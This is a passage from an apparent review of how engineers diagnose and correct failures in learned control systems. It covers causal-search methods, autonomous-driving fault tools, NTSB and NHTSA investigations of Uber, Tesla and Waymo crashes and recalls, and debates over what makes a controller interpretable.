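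Failing to find a table that avoids the crash among 3,838 random samples is weak evidence for clearing a controller. Suppose a controller avoids a crash only if it chooses correctly between braking and holding speed in each of 20 cells. Only about one random table in a million makes all 20 choices correctly, so 3,838 samples would almost certainly miss them all, even though such tables exist. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny fraction of an enormous set of tables can still be a very large number.

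Finding that the controller's outputs caused a crash does not prove that the controller was faulty either. Suppose an engineer has already corrected the controller in the crash with two faults, so only the distance estimate is wrong. The search can still find a table that prevents the crash, such as one that starts braking when the estimate is 31 metres. It will then report the correct controller's outputs as the cause, because a different controller could have compensated for the bad estimate. This can happen in a closed loop whenever the controller has enough influence to compensate for another component's mistake. To call the controller faulty, the engineer also needs a requirement that it violated.

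Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, look for the controller's earliest bad decision. They give each time step its own variables because Halpern and Pearl's causal models normally exclude feedback. A command can then affect the next position without circular equations. Their program searches recorded runs for a decision that preceded the failure in one run. It must also find a run in which neither the decision nor the failure occurred, and it checks that the decision led to failure in every run that was similar in the relevant ways. In their mountain-car example, the car failed because it pushed right at the first step. In another run it pushed left first, picked up speed and reached the target.

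The method was also applied to a simulated lunar lander trained by reinforcement learning and to a conventional autopilot for an F-16 fighter. An engineer can look up a single command in the log much more easily than 153 table entries. However, the result holds only for the recorded runs, and one more recording could overturn it. The program also omits the requirement that a cause contain nothing unnecessary.

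### Changing the surroundings

Investigators can also leave the controller unchanged and change what it encounters. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated car. A neural network steers the car along a track with obstacles, using laser scans of what lies ahead.

One approach adapts a method for explaining image classifiers, which blacks out parts of a picture to find the smallest set of pixels that still produces the same label. Simply removing obstacles to find the smallest set that still makes the car crash can give wrong answers, because a car senses its surroundings gradually, whereas a classifier receives the whole picture at once. A car that crashes early never scans the obstacles further along the track, yet a simple search may include them in the explanation. Removing an obstacle may also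 make the car crash somewhere else, and a test that records only whether there was a crash will count that as the same failure.

Elimelech and colleagues allow only obstacles that the car observed before the crash. In their experiments, a replay counts as reproducing the failure only if the car hits the same obstacle. They keep the shape of the track fixed, so each explanation applies only to that track.

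The simplest algorithm tries every combination of the observed obstacles. This finds the smallest explanation, but each additional obstacle doubles the number of simulator runs. The alternative first removes obstacles at random in 100 to 300 runs and uses the results to estimate each obstacle's responsibility. It then adds obstacles to an empty track, starting with the most responsible, until the same crash happens. An optional last step tries every combination within that group to look for a smaller explanation.

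The researchers compared the algorithms on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians, and the guided search figures include the optional last step.

| Obstacles on track | Runs, every combination | Runs, guided by 100 samples | Runs, guided by 200 samples | Obstacles in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 2 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 3 |
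| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 3 |

With 200 samples, the guided search needed about two-thirds fewer runs than trying everything on the two more crowded tracks, but more runs on the other two. With 100 samples, the ranking for 15 obstacles was so poor that the extra runs in the last step cancelled the reduction. Without that step, the guided search with 100 samples needed 105 to 109 runs, but the median explanation contained between 5 and 9.5 obstacles.

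An engineer can use the result as a compact test, since three obstacles are enough to reproduce a crash that originally happened among 15. But every replay uses the same network and scanner, so the engineer can't tell from the experiment which of them was at fault. Removing one of the three obstacles from the original track might not prevent the crash, because the 12 obstacles left out of the test would still be there.

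Removing an obstacle is also a crude change. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash that would not have happened if any one of five obstacles had been missing, so all five had a responsibility of 1 and could not be ranked. The paper extends the method by moving obstacles instead of removing them. An obstacle's responsibility becomes 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that prevents the crash. The five obstacles then scored 0.36, 0.38, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.90, and the top three were the ones needed to reproduce the crash.

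They tested this on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, with 10 to 14 obstacles on 15 kinds of track. The new ranking consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs than the old one. Many crashes have several possible explanations, so they also measured how early each ranking covered all of them. The new ranking did better in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and obstacle count, and tied in the remaining one. Users still have to choose how to measure distance, and in real traffic it isn't obvious whether moving a lorry a metre should count the same as moving a cyclist a metre.

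### Tools for driving software

Driving software with separate modules gives investigators more evidence, because they can record the messages between perception, prediction, planning and control. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses these messages to narrow the search. The tool replays a crash and changes the surroundings as little as possible until the crash no longer happens. This identifies the object that triggered the crash and produces a very similar run without one. The tool then compares the messages in the two runs to find the module whose output diverged first before the crash. Finally, it searches that module's settings for a small change that prevents the crash without affecting how the car drove beforehand.

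In one test, an open-source driving system called LAV stopped abruptly in a roundabout. When the tool removed a red truck from the scene, the car drove on. LAV uses a neural network to estimate the probability that the car should brake, based on camera images, and brakes when the estimate is above 0.1. The truck had raised the estimate from nearly zero to about 0.2. With the threshold raised to 0.5, the car drove through the roundabout with the truck still there.

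Feng and colleagues tested the tool on 144 simulated crashes and emergency stops involving LAV and Baidu's Apollo. The cases fell into 12 types and came from earlier studies that had confirmed their causes. The tool found the responsible setting for ten of the types. For the other two, which covered seven cases, no setting could help because the software lacked a necessary feature, such as avoiding vehicles that approach from the side. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and finding the right module first reduced the number to search by about 86 per cent. A search through all 1,114 found nothing in 12 hours.

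However, a setting that prevents the crash is not necessarily the defect. In the roundabout, the mistake was the network's reaction to a red truck. Raising the threshold hides that mistake, and the car will then not brake for a real red light to which the network gives a probability of 0.3. In another type of case, LAV stopped for the wrong traffic light, and the tool proposed a threshold of 0.90. The researchers checked 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenes and found that every new setting improved the overall success rate, but this test would not reveal problems in very different situations. They note that a person still has to work out why a setting mattered, and that the tool does not fix the problem.

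*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses crash recordings without replaying them. It uses the later part of a recording to check the earlier part. If Apollo expected another car to turn off and the recording shows that the other car went straight on, the prediction was wrong. If the prediction was right, the tool checks the plan, and then whether Apollo's car followed it.

The tool found contributing events in 103 of 110 recordings of simulated crashes. In all 103, one of these events was the car going out of control, because every crash took place in rain or snow. Without a replay on a dry road, it is hard to know how many of the skids helped cause the crash. The researchers also inserted known faults into Apollo and collected 1,206 more crashes. The tool was right about 96 per cent of the crashes with prediction faults and 86 per cent of those with planning faults. When it was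 wrong, there were often several linked events, such as an unwise decision to overtake that led to a skid. Some of the inserted faults were much cruder than most real ones, including one that made Apollo treat every vehicle it detected as unimportant.

Both tools need separate modules. Feng and colleagues note that if a single network handled everything from sensors to steering, their tool could still find the red truck, but it would have no separate module to identify.

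### What a replay depends on

These experiments all used failures that had happened in a simulator, so the investigators could reproduce them accurately. Feng and colleagues explain that companies usually keep their crash data to themselves, and that real-world experiments are often too expensive. After a crash on a road, investigators would first have to reconstruct the scene, and an error in the reconstruction could look like a fault in a component. The cruise-control network trained without friction would keep its distance in a replay that also left out friction, so investigators would have no failure to study. If the corrected car brakes earlier, the driver behind would probably have reacted, but a replay that moves the other vehicles along their recorded paths leaves out that reaction.

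Lu and colleagues assume that the same starting state always leads to the same result, and Elimelech and colleagues make a similar assumption about runs in the same surroundings. Feng and colleagues point out that, in practice, two runs with the same set-up can differ. One safe replay is therefore weak evidence that a correction worked. If the uncorrected car crashes in one replay out of five, an engineer needs 14 safe replays in a row before the probability of getting them by luck falls below 5 per cent.

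The amount of computation required is the most severe limit on the search for a better controller. The mountain car has two inputs and needed a table of 252 cells. The cruise-control network has five inputs, and dividing each into 18 intervals would produce about 1.9 million cells. A table for camera images, which have thousands of pixels or more, would be far too large to search. Faster computers will only partly help, because deciding whether something is an actual cause is DP-complete, and every known method for such problems can take exponentially longer as the model grows.

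A method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot explain why the network learned the wrong behaviour, even with a perfect simulator and unlimited computing time. Two networks that give the same output for every input would get the same diagnosis, even if correcting one required more training examples and correcting the other required a different reward.

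## What have investigations of real failures been able to establish?

After a crash on a public road, investigators have to start from whatever the vehicle recorded. In the United States, two agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause of accidents and makes recommendations, but does not assign blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that asked NASA about Toyota's throttle, looks for defects and oversees recalls. The cars they investigate combine trained parts with hand-written rules, and the published documents generally don't show which parts were trained and which were written by hand.

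### A pedal reading in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car had been in self-driving mode. According to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), the NTSB found that the driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car hit the house at more than 70 mph, on a street with a 30 mph limit.

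The investigators learned this without looking inside a neural network. Either the software or the pedal could have commanded the acceleration, and the data pointed to the pedal. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) states the conclusion cautiously. Some caution is right, because a pedal reading comes from a sensor, and NASA's engineers found a Toyota pedal whose sensor circuit had failed. The reading also doesn't show why the driver pressed the pedal, or whether something the software did beforehand prompted it. Investigators can't determine from a log whether a car should accept full acceleration on a residential street, because that is a question about the car's requirements.

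Police arrested the driver for manslaughter. As of mid-July, he had not entered a plea, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and NHTSA was running its own inquiry. The NTSB had not called for a correction to the software in anything it had published.

### The changing labels in Tempe

The most detailed public reconstruction is of an older crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber gave the NTSB its recordings of the trip and, when investigators asked, a playback of the sensor data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software labelled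 the woman and where it expected her to go. Radar detected her first, and the labels after that came from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | – |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | – |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | – |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | – |
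| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates: vehicle, unknown | alternates: next lane, stationary | – |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | – |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency; braking held back |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alarm and gradual slowing |

The investigators could use this log to trace the bad predictions to a rule that discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. The software predicted an object's path from those positions and from a typical goal for objects of that kind, such as following the lane. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a new object each time her label changed. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly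 in the car's path.

A second rule delayed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or building up the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but she got no signal that it had begun. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been glancing down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

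The car was probably already too close to the woman to stop within those limits when the pause, the most conspicuous fault, began. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it needed about 42 metres, because the braking could build up only slowly. It was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the collision, when the software classified the woman as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. When the software detected the emergency, about 22 metres remained. Tempe's police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road surface, which from its speed at that moment takes 21 metres. Full braking then, with no pause and no limits, would have stopped the car just short of her or made the impact far slower.

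The log let investigators find two rules that an engineer could name and change, which would have been much harder with an end-to-end network that produced no labels. It did not show why the labels kept changing. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical study behind the main report, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. That explains the missing "pedestrian" label, but not the switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The report also does not identify which parts of the system Uber had trained.

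The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The board's findings, though not its probable cause, also cover the software's inability to classify the woman and predict her path, the rule on emergency braking, and Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. The probable cause named by an investigation of a whole accident can therefore be of little use to a software engineer, who has to look for the useful diagnosis in the technical findings.

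Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, removed the one-second pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When the NTSB asked what difference this would have made, Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. This was a replay of the kind described earlier, run by the manufacturer, and it tested many changes at once. Because the new version recognised the pedestrian early, the replay can't show whether keeping the earlier positions would have been enough by itself.

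There is little public evidence about whether the corrections worked. Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and at the end of August 2019 it was still testing at no more than 25 mph. It reported no increase in false alarms at that speed, but driving at 25 mph is a much easier test than driving at 44 mph, as the Tempe car was.

### Waymo's school buses

The best-documented case of failures continuing after a correction involves Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In autumn 2025, its cars in Austin and Atlanta were passing school buses that had stopped for children and had their red lights flashing. In many cases, the car slowed or stopped correctly but then drove on too soon.

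Waymo explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA to recall 3,067 cars. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the school bus, and moved the car on to clear the road. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, while looking into a rise in such events.

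Waymo's account explains the failure clearly at the level of components. The failure resembles the one in the captioning system, where correcting one part made another part's output worse. The feature for priority vehicles had not caused this problem until Waymo changed the predictions it used. But Waymo does not say whether it had trained the new prediction method, or why the method misjudged stationary buses.

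Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025. It made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way. By this description, Waymo corrected the decision that used the prediction, and nothing in the form indicates that it corrected the prediction itself. The update also improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways.

Reports of violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which Austin's school district counted 19 violations, including five after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. But school officials pointed to at least three incidents after the update was fully installed, according to The Washington Times (2025). By late January, the district's count had reached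 23, according to Education Week (2026), and the NTSB had opened an investigation.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. This doesn't show that the update had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the period since the update has been much longer, so most incidents could fall after it even if they had become much rarer. Outsiders can't work out the rate because NHTSA marked the total count as confidential in its published summary, as the blog post Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The post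 also quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March.

One of the later incidents had a cause that the recall form doesn't mention. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. The car's software then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports these facts as preliminary and notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

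The car broke the law even though the update may have done exactly what Waymo intended. The assistant's answer looks like a cause by the but-for test, since the car was already stopped and would probably have stayed there without it. It is less clear why the software needed an assistant's help with a bus that had its lights flashing and two stop arms extended, or why a wrong answer was enough to set the car moving. Correcting the priority rule would not solve either problem. In November 2026 the NTSB was still investigating the school-bus incidents and had published no probable cause.

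### Floods and closed freeway lanes

Two other Waymo recalls show why investigators need to know what the software had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded stretch that it could not safely cross. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) therefore places the fault in the car's response to the water, not in its detection. Waymo still had no immediate repair. As an interim remedy, it began the same day to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely, and in May it was still developing the final remedy.

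The other recall concerned construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These are different faults, since software can recognise a construction zone and still choose the wrong path. Different cars may have had different faults, or Waymo may have been unable to tell which fault was responsible. Its update, which every driverless car had by 29 June, addressed both possibilities and also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

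The problem recurred in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. One Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

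Waymo filed two recalls in November, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software fix for that problem at the end of the month, so the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed the software update for this second problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

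The June update may have failed, or the autumn incidents may have had a different cause that produced the same visible result, as with the school bus on 12 January. Waymo's published explanations are not enough to tell which.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and Full Self-Driving now relies on cameras alone. To compensate for the cameras' weaknesses, Tesla added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software that is meant to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions impair the view and warn the driver in time. NHTSA began investigating crashes in these conditions in October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, according to the Associated Press.

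NHTSA identified nine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, one of them fatal. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

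In a fault tree, an analyst might put these two failures under an AND gate, because the car crashes only if it fails to detect the vehicle ahead and the driver gets no useful warning. Requiring both failures adds little protection if detecting the vehicle and warning the driver depend on the same images. Glare that hides the vehicle can also prevent the software from detecting the glare. NHTSA does not explain why the detection system missed the conditions, so this explanation of the crashes is plausible but unconfirmed.

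The agency learned even less about the fix. Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the update or which cars had it, so it could not compare crashes before and after.

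NHTSA could not be sure of the number of crashes either. Tesla said limitations in its internal data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying every relevant crash, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Nine is therefore a minimum, and it is hard to judge whether a repair reduced failures without knowing how many occurred.

### Who holds the evidence

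In all these cases the investigators depended heavily on the companies whose products they were examining. Uber supplied the Tempe log, the playback and the simulation of its corrected software, and a senior Uber employee was a member of the NTSB's vehicle automation group for the crash. Waymo and the Austin school district are both parties to the NTSB's school-bus investigation. Investigators need the companies' help because few outsiders would know how to interpret the recordings, but this arrangement leaves them with little means of checking what a company tells them. The company also decides what to record, unless a rule requires otherwise.

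Regulators can also be slow to learn of a fix. On 24 November 2025, a week after Waymo had finished installing its school-bus update, the head of NHTSA's defects office was still asking the company by email whether a fix existed (Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, so the district could prove without Waymo's help that the violations had happened and that they continued after the update. The videos could not show the cause, since a car that drives on because its software misjudged the bus looks the same as one that drives on because a person in Michigan typed "No".

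The logs were most useful when they recorded a human-readable signal at the point of failure, such as a pedal position, an object's label or the detection of water. None of the agencies' documents explains why a trained component produced a particular output, though the companies may know more than they have published, and the Katy case did not require such an explanation. All of these cases involve road vehicles, and a chemical plant or an aircraft would leave different records.

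Both Uber's and Waymo's updates also combined the correction for the known fault with other improvements. This is sensible for a company that wants safer cars quickly, but it makes the diagnosis hard to test. If the failures stop, nobody outside the company can tell which change stopped them, and if they continue, the company may have misidentified the cause, corrected it badly or run into a different fault.

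## What does it mean for a controller to be interpretable, and how is that tested?

The crash investigators learned most from signals a person could read, such as a pedal position or an object's label. Engineers who want to be able to read the controller itself in this way usually say it should be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand. Bosio and Mueller start from the same definition.

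Because the definition mentions a human, judging whether a controller is interpretable requires both examining the controller and finding out whether people understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers often skipped this second step and relied on "you'll know it when you see it".

They also argue that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because the problem has been studied thoroughly and the system tested in real use. Their examples include aircraft collision avoidance, which must be in the second group. Explanations are needed when designers cannot write down everything they want from a system. For example, nobody can list every scene a self-driving car will meet, so the tests will have gaps, and an explanation may reveal one.

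### Three ways to test it

The most demanding test has the people who do the real job carry it out. For example, researchers could give accident investigators a controller and the log of a failure, then measure how often they find the fault. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well people do when given explanations written by another person.

Experts are expensive, so researchers often give simpler tasks to people without special training. In forward simulation, a person sees the controller and an input and predicts the output. For the faulty braking rule described earlier, researchers might ask whether the car will brake when the gap is 25.5 metres and the closing speed is 20 m/s. The correct answer is that it will hold its speed. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have changed it. Here, a gap of 25 metres or less would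 have made the car brake.

The cheapest tests involve no people and instead measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of branches in a decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a command. The count is informative only if earlier experiments have shown that people understand smaller trees better.

There is no standard procedure even for the simple tasks. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and others about how the formula behaves when one variable varies over a range. An earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a model's actual output. A controller might do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

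### What there is to understand

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things that people may mean when they call a model transparent.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. A person can work through the braking rule in a few seconds. The small cruise-control network requires about 1,700 multiplications, so at ten seconds each, a person would need nearly five hours to reproduce one command, which covers a tenth of a second of driving.

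Lipton points out that a large model may need only a few steps to produce an output. A decision tree with 20 levels of questions can have more than a million endings, but each command depends on only 20 answers. An investigator could follow one decision through this tree, but an engineer could not hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore argues that trees, lists of rules and linear formulas are not inherently interpretable, since a large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* leaves open whether a rule-based system keeps its advantage when it grows from 200 rules to 100,000, and how much of a system's transparency comes from the interface people use to inspect it.

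A model is decomposable if each of its parts has a meaning of its own. The numbers in the braking rule do, unlike the network's weights. Even a part that seems meaningful can mislead. In Lipton's example of a formula for predicting flu, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the formula also includes factors such as old age.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For simple linear models, training provably reaches a single best solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Bosio and Mueller's controllers are short programs that a person can simulate, but a large language model proposes them and a search keeps the ones that score well. Bosio and Mueller describe this as moving the black box from the running machine to the design stage. This is a good trade for someone tracing a fault, because the machine runs only the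 program. However, an investigator who asks why the program contains a particular threshold may learn only that the program scored well.

Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three properties and still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that no single definition of interpretability can serve every field, but argues that for important decisions people should use models that are readable in themselves, instead of training a black box and then a second model to explain it. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, while one that matches it 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent and leaves engineers to "troubleshoot two models rather than one".

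Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must perform worse. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

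Rudin's evidence comes from predictions about subjects such as electrical cables, patients and people awaiting trial, where no controller has to respond ten times a second to the results of its own actions. Her argument also works best when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities. The cruise-control network has five such inputs, but a network that steers from camera images has none, and she acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

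### One crash, three readers

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the right explanation depends on how much time people have, what they already know, and whether they want to understand one decision or a general pattern. The cruise-control crash shows how much these needs can differ.

When the slower car pulled in 27.5 metres ahead, braking needed 25 metres, so at a closing speed of 20 m/s the driver had about an eighth of a second to take over. No explanation could have helped at that point. A warning light showing that the system had detected the obstacle might have falsely reassured the driver, because the system had detected it but was still about to brake too late. The driver needed to know before the trip that this system may brake too late when a much slower car cuts in.

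The design engineer needs to know every situation in which the rule goes wrong. If the closing speed is v m/s, the car wrongly holds its speed exactly when the gap is more than v²/16 metres but no more than v²/16 + 0.1v metres. At 20 m/s, this means gaps between 25 and 27 metres, and at 10 m/s, between 6.25 and 7.25 metres. This description would be useless to most drivers.

The accident investigator has months to work but has to explain a single command, the decision at 0.1 seconds to hold speed. The manufacturer may dispute the explanation, so every part of it has to be checkable. Lipton similarly argues that when people have a right to contest an automated decision, a useful explanation has to make claims that can be proved false, and give people a way to change the decision if those claims are wrong.

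A neural network could satisfy one of these readers but not another. Engineers can write an accurate warning for drivers from test results, without knowing anything about the weights. The investigator can obtain the exact weighted sum behind one command, but that sum is little help to the design engineer in other situations.

### Bosio and Mueller's argument

The engineer also has to correct the controller, and this is where Bosio and Mueller want to extend the definition. Their argument has four steps:

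1. In many control systems, guaranteeing safe operation is essential.
2. Engineers must therefore be able to inspect such a system and understand which building block led to a failure.
3. They cannot do this when the building blocks include black boxes such as neural networks.
4. Interpretability in learned control should therefore include "the capacity to modify it with a clear understanding of the consequences", as well as the ability to read the logic and at least partly understand it.

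The third step is too strong, but it is true that when the fault is inside the network, investigators usually cannot find a part that corresponds to it.

The fourth step follows from the others only with the added premise that people trace faults in order to correct them. Finding the part that failed requires knowing what the machine did, but modifying that part safely also requires knowing what the machine will do afterwards. The premise holds for most engineering work, though less so for a trial that has to decide who is liable. With it, the argument shows that safety-critical control needs safe modification, but not that "interpretability" is the right name for this requirement. An engineer could just as well call it maintainability. The name matters less than the requirement, which is much easier to test than a general request for understanding.

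A group working on mathematical control laws had made a similar point four years earlier. Quade, Isele and Abel (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning Control*, used an evolutionary search to find formulas that control two oscillators, each of which swings back and forth by itself and pulls slightly on the other. One of the formulas was

u = −k × v₀

where u is the control signal, v₀ is the speed of the first oscillator and k is an adjustable number. With k = 1, this law brought the oscillators into step in one experiment. With k at about 26, the same law drove them out of step in another experiment, which started from different settings.

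This formula is easy to read, but nobody could tell from it which effect a given k would have. To find out, Quade and colleagues derived approximate equations for the size and timing of the swings, then used a standard program to follow the solutions as k changed. For one strength of the pull between the oscillators, the synchronised solution disappeared when k rose above about 0.05. The search had therefore chosen a k far larger than was necessary to separate the oscillators, because its score rewarded any value that worked. They conclude that an engineer can adjust such a law "while understanding what will be happening".

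In this example, analysis made the consequences understandable, and the analysis was possible because the formula was short. Quade and colleagues say that a neural network could not be analysed this way. That is also too strong as a general claim about predicting consequences, since Tran and colleagues' tool could calculate what a small cruise-control network would do in a model of the car. But their result applied to one fixed network and did not provide a number that engineers could adjust with a known effect.

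### Four conditions for a safe change

Bosio and Mueller do not say how to measure "a clear understanding of the consequences". Their demand can be divided into four conditions that engineers can check separately. The last column applies them to the faulty braking rule.

| Condition | How to check it | The braking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the relevant logic | Engineers name the responsible part, and changing it changes the bad command | One line, found by entering the logged numbers |
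| Predict the effect of the change | Engineers write down what will change before they run anything | The car brakes instead of holding speed at gaps from v²/16 to v²/16 + 0.1v |
| Leave other behaviour intact | Engineers compare the old and new controllers everywhere else | Same command for every other gap and speed, but whole drives may differ |
| Confirm the result | Engineers collect evidence that does not depend on their own reading of the code | Replay of the crash, all earlier tests, and a proof for the assumed braking rate |

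The third condition is hard to meet in a closed loop. The corrected rule changes the command only for a narrow range of gaps, but a car that brakes earlier reaches situations it would not have reached under the old rule, and the driver behind has to react to the earlier braking. Comparing commands one input at a time misses these effects, so engineers also have to compare complete drives.

A neural network does badly on the first three conditions, because no weight stands for a requirement and changing a weight usually affects behavior in unrelated situations. On the fourth condition, engineers can replay a crash and rerun every test with a network as easily as with a program. Readability therefore gives little advantage on that condition, except that it may make a proof easier to find.

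The table also separates understanding a controller from modifying it safely, and either is possible without the other. Uber's engineers understood the rule that delayed emergency braking for one second, because they had written it to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking. But they could not tell from the rule alone what removing it would do, because that depended on the traffic and on how often the rest of the software raised false alarms.

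Suppose engineers leave the cruise-control network as it is and add a separate rule that orders full braking whenever the corrected formula requires it. If the measurements are accurate and the brakes deliver the assumed force, the car will keep enough room to stop behind a vehicle moving at a steady speed. The engineers can justify this change without knowing why the network brakes late, though they may not know how often the new rule will interrupt normal driving.

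Bosio and Mueller's definition therefore combines how readable a controller is with how safely engineers can edit it. Engineers would do better to measure these separately, because editing a readable controller may still be dangerous, and a manufacturer can sometimes make a controller safer without being able to read it.

### Is the concept worth keeping?

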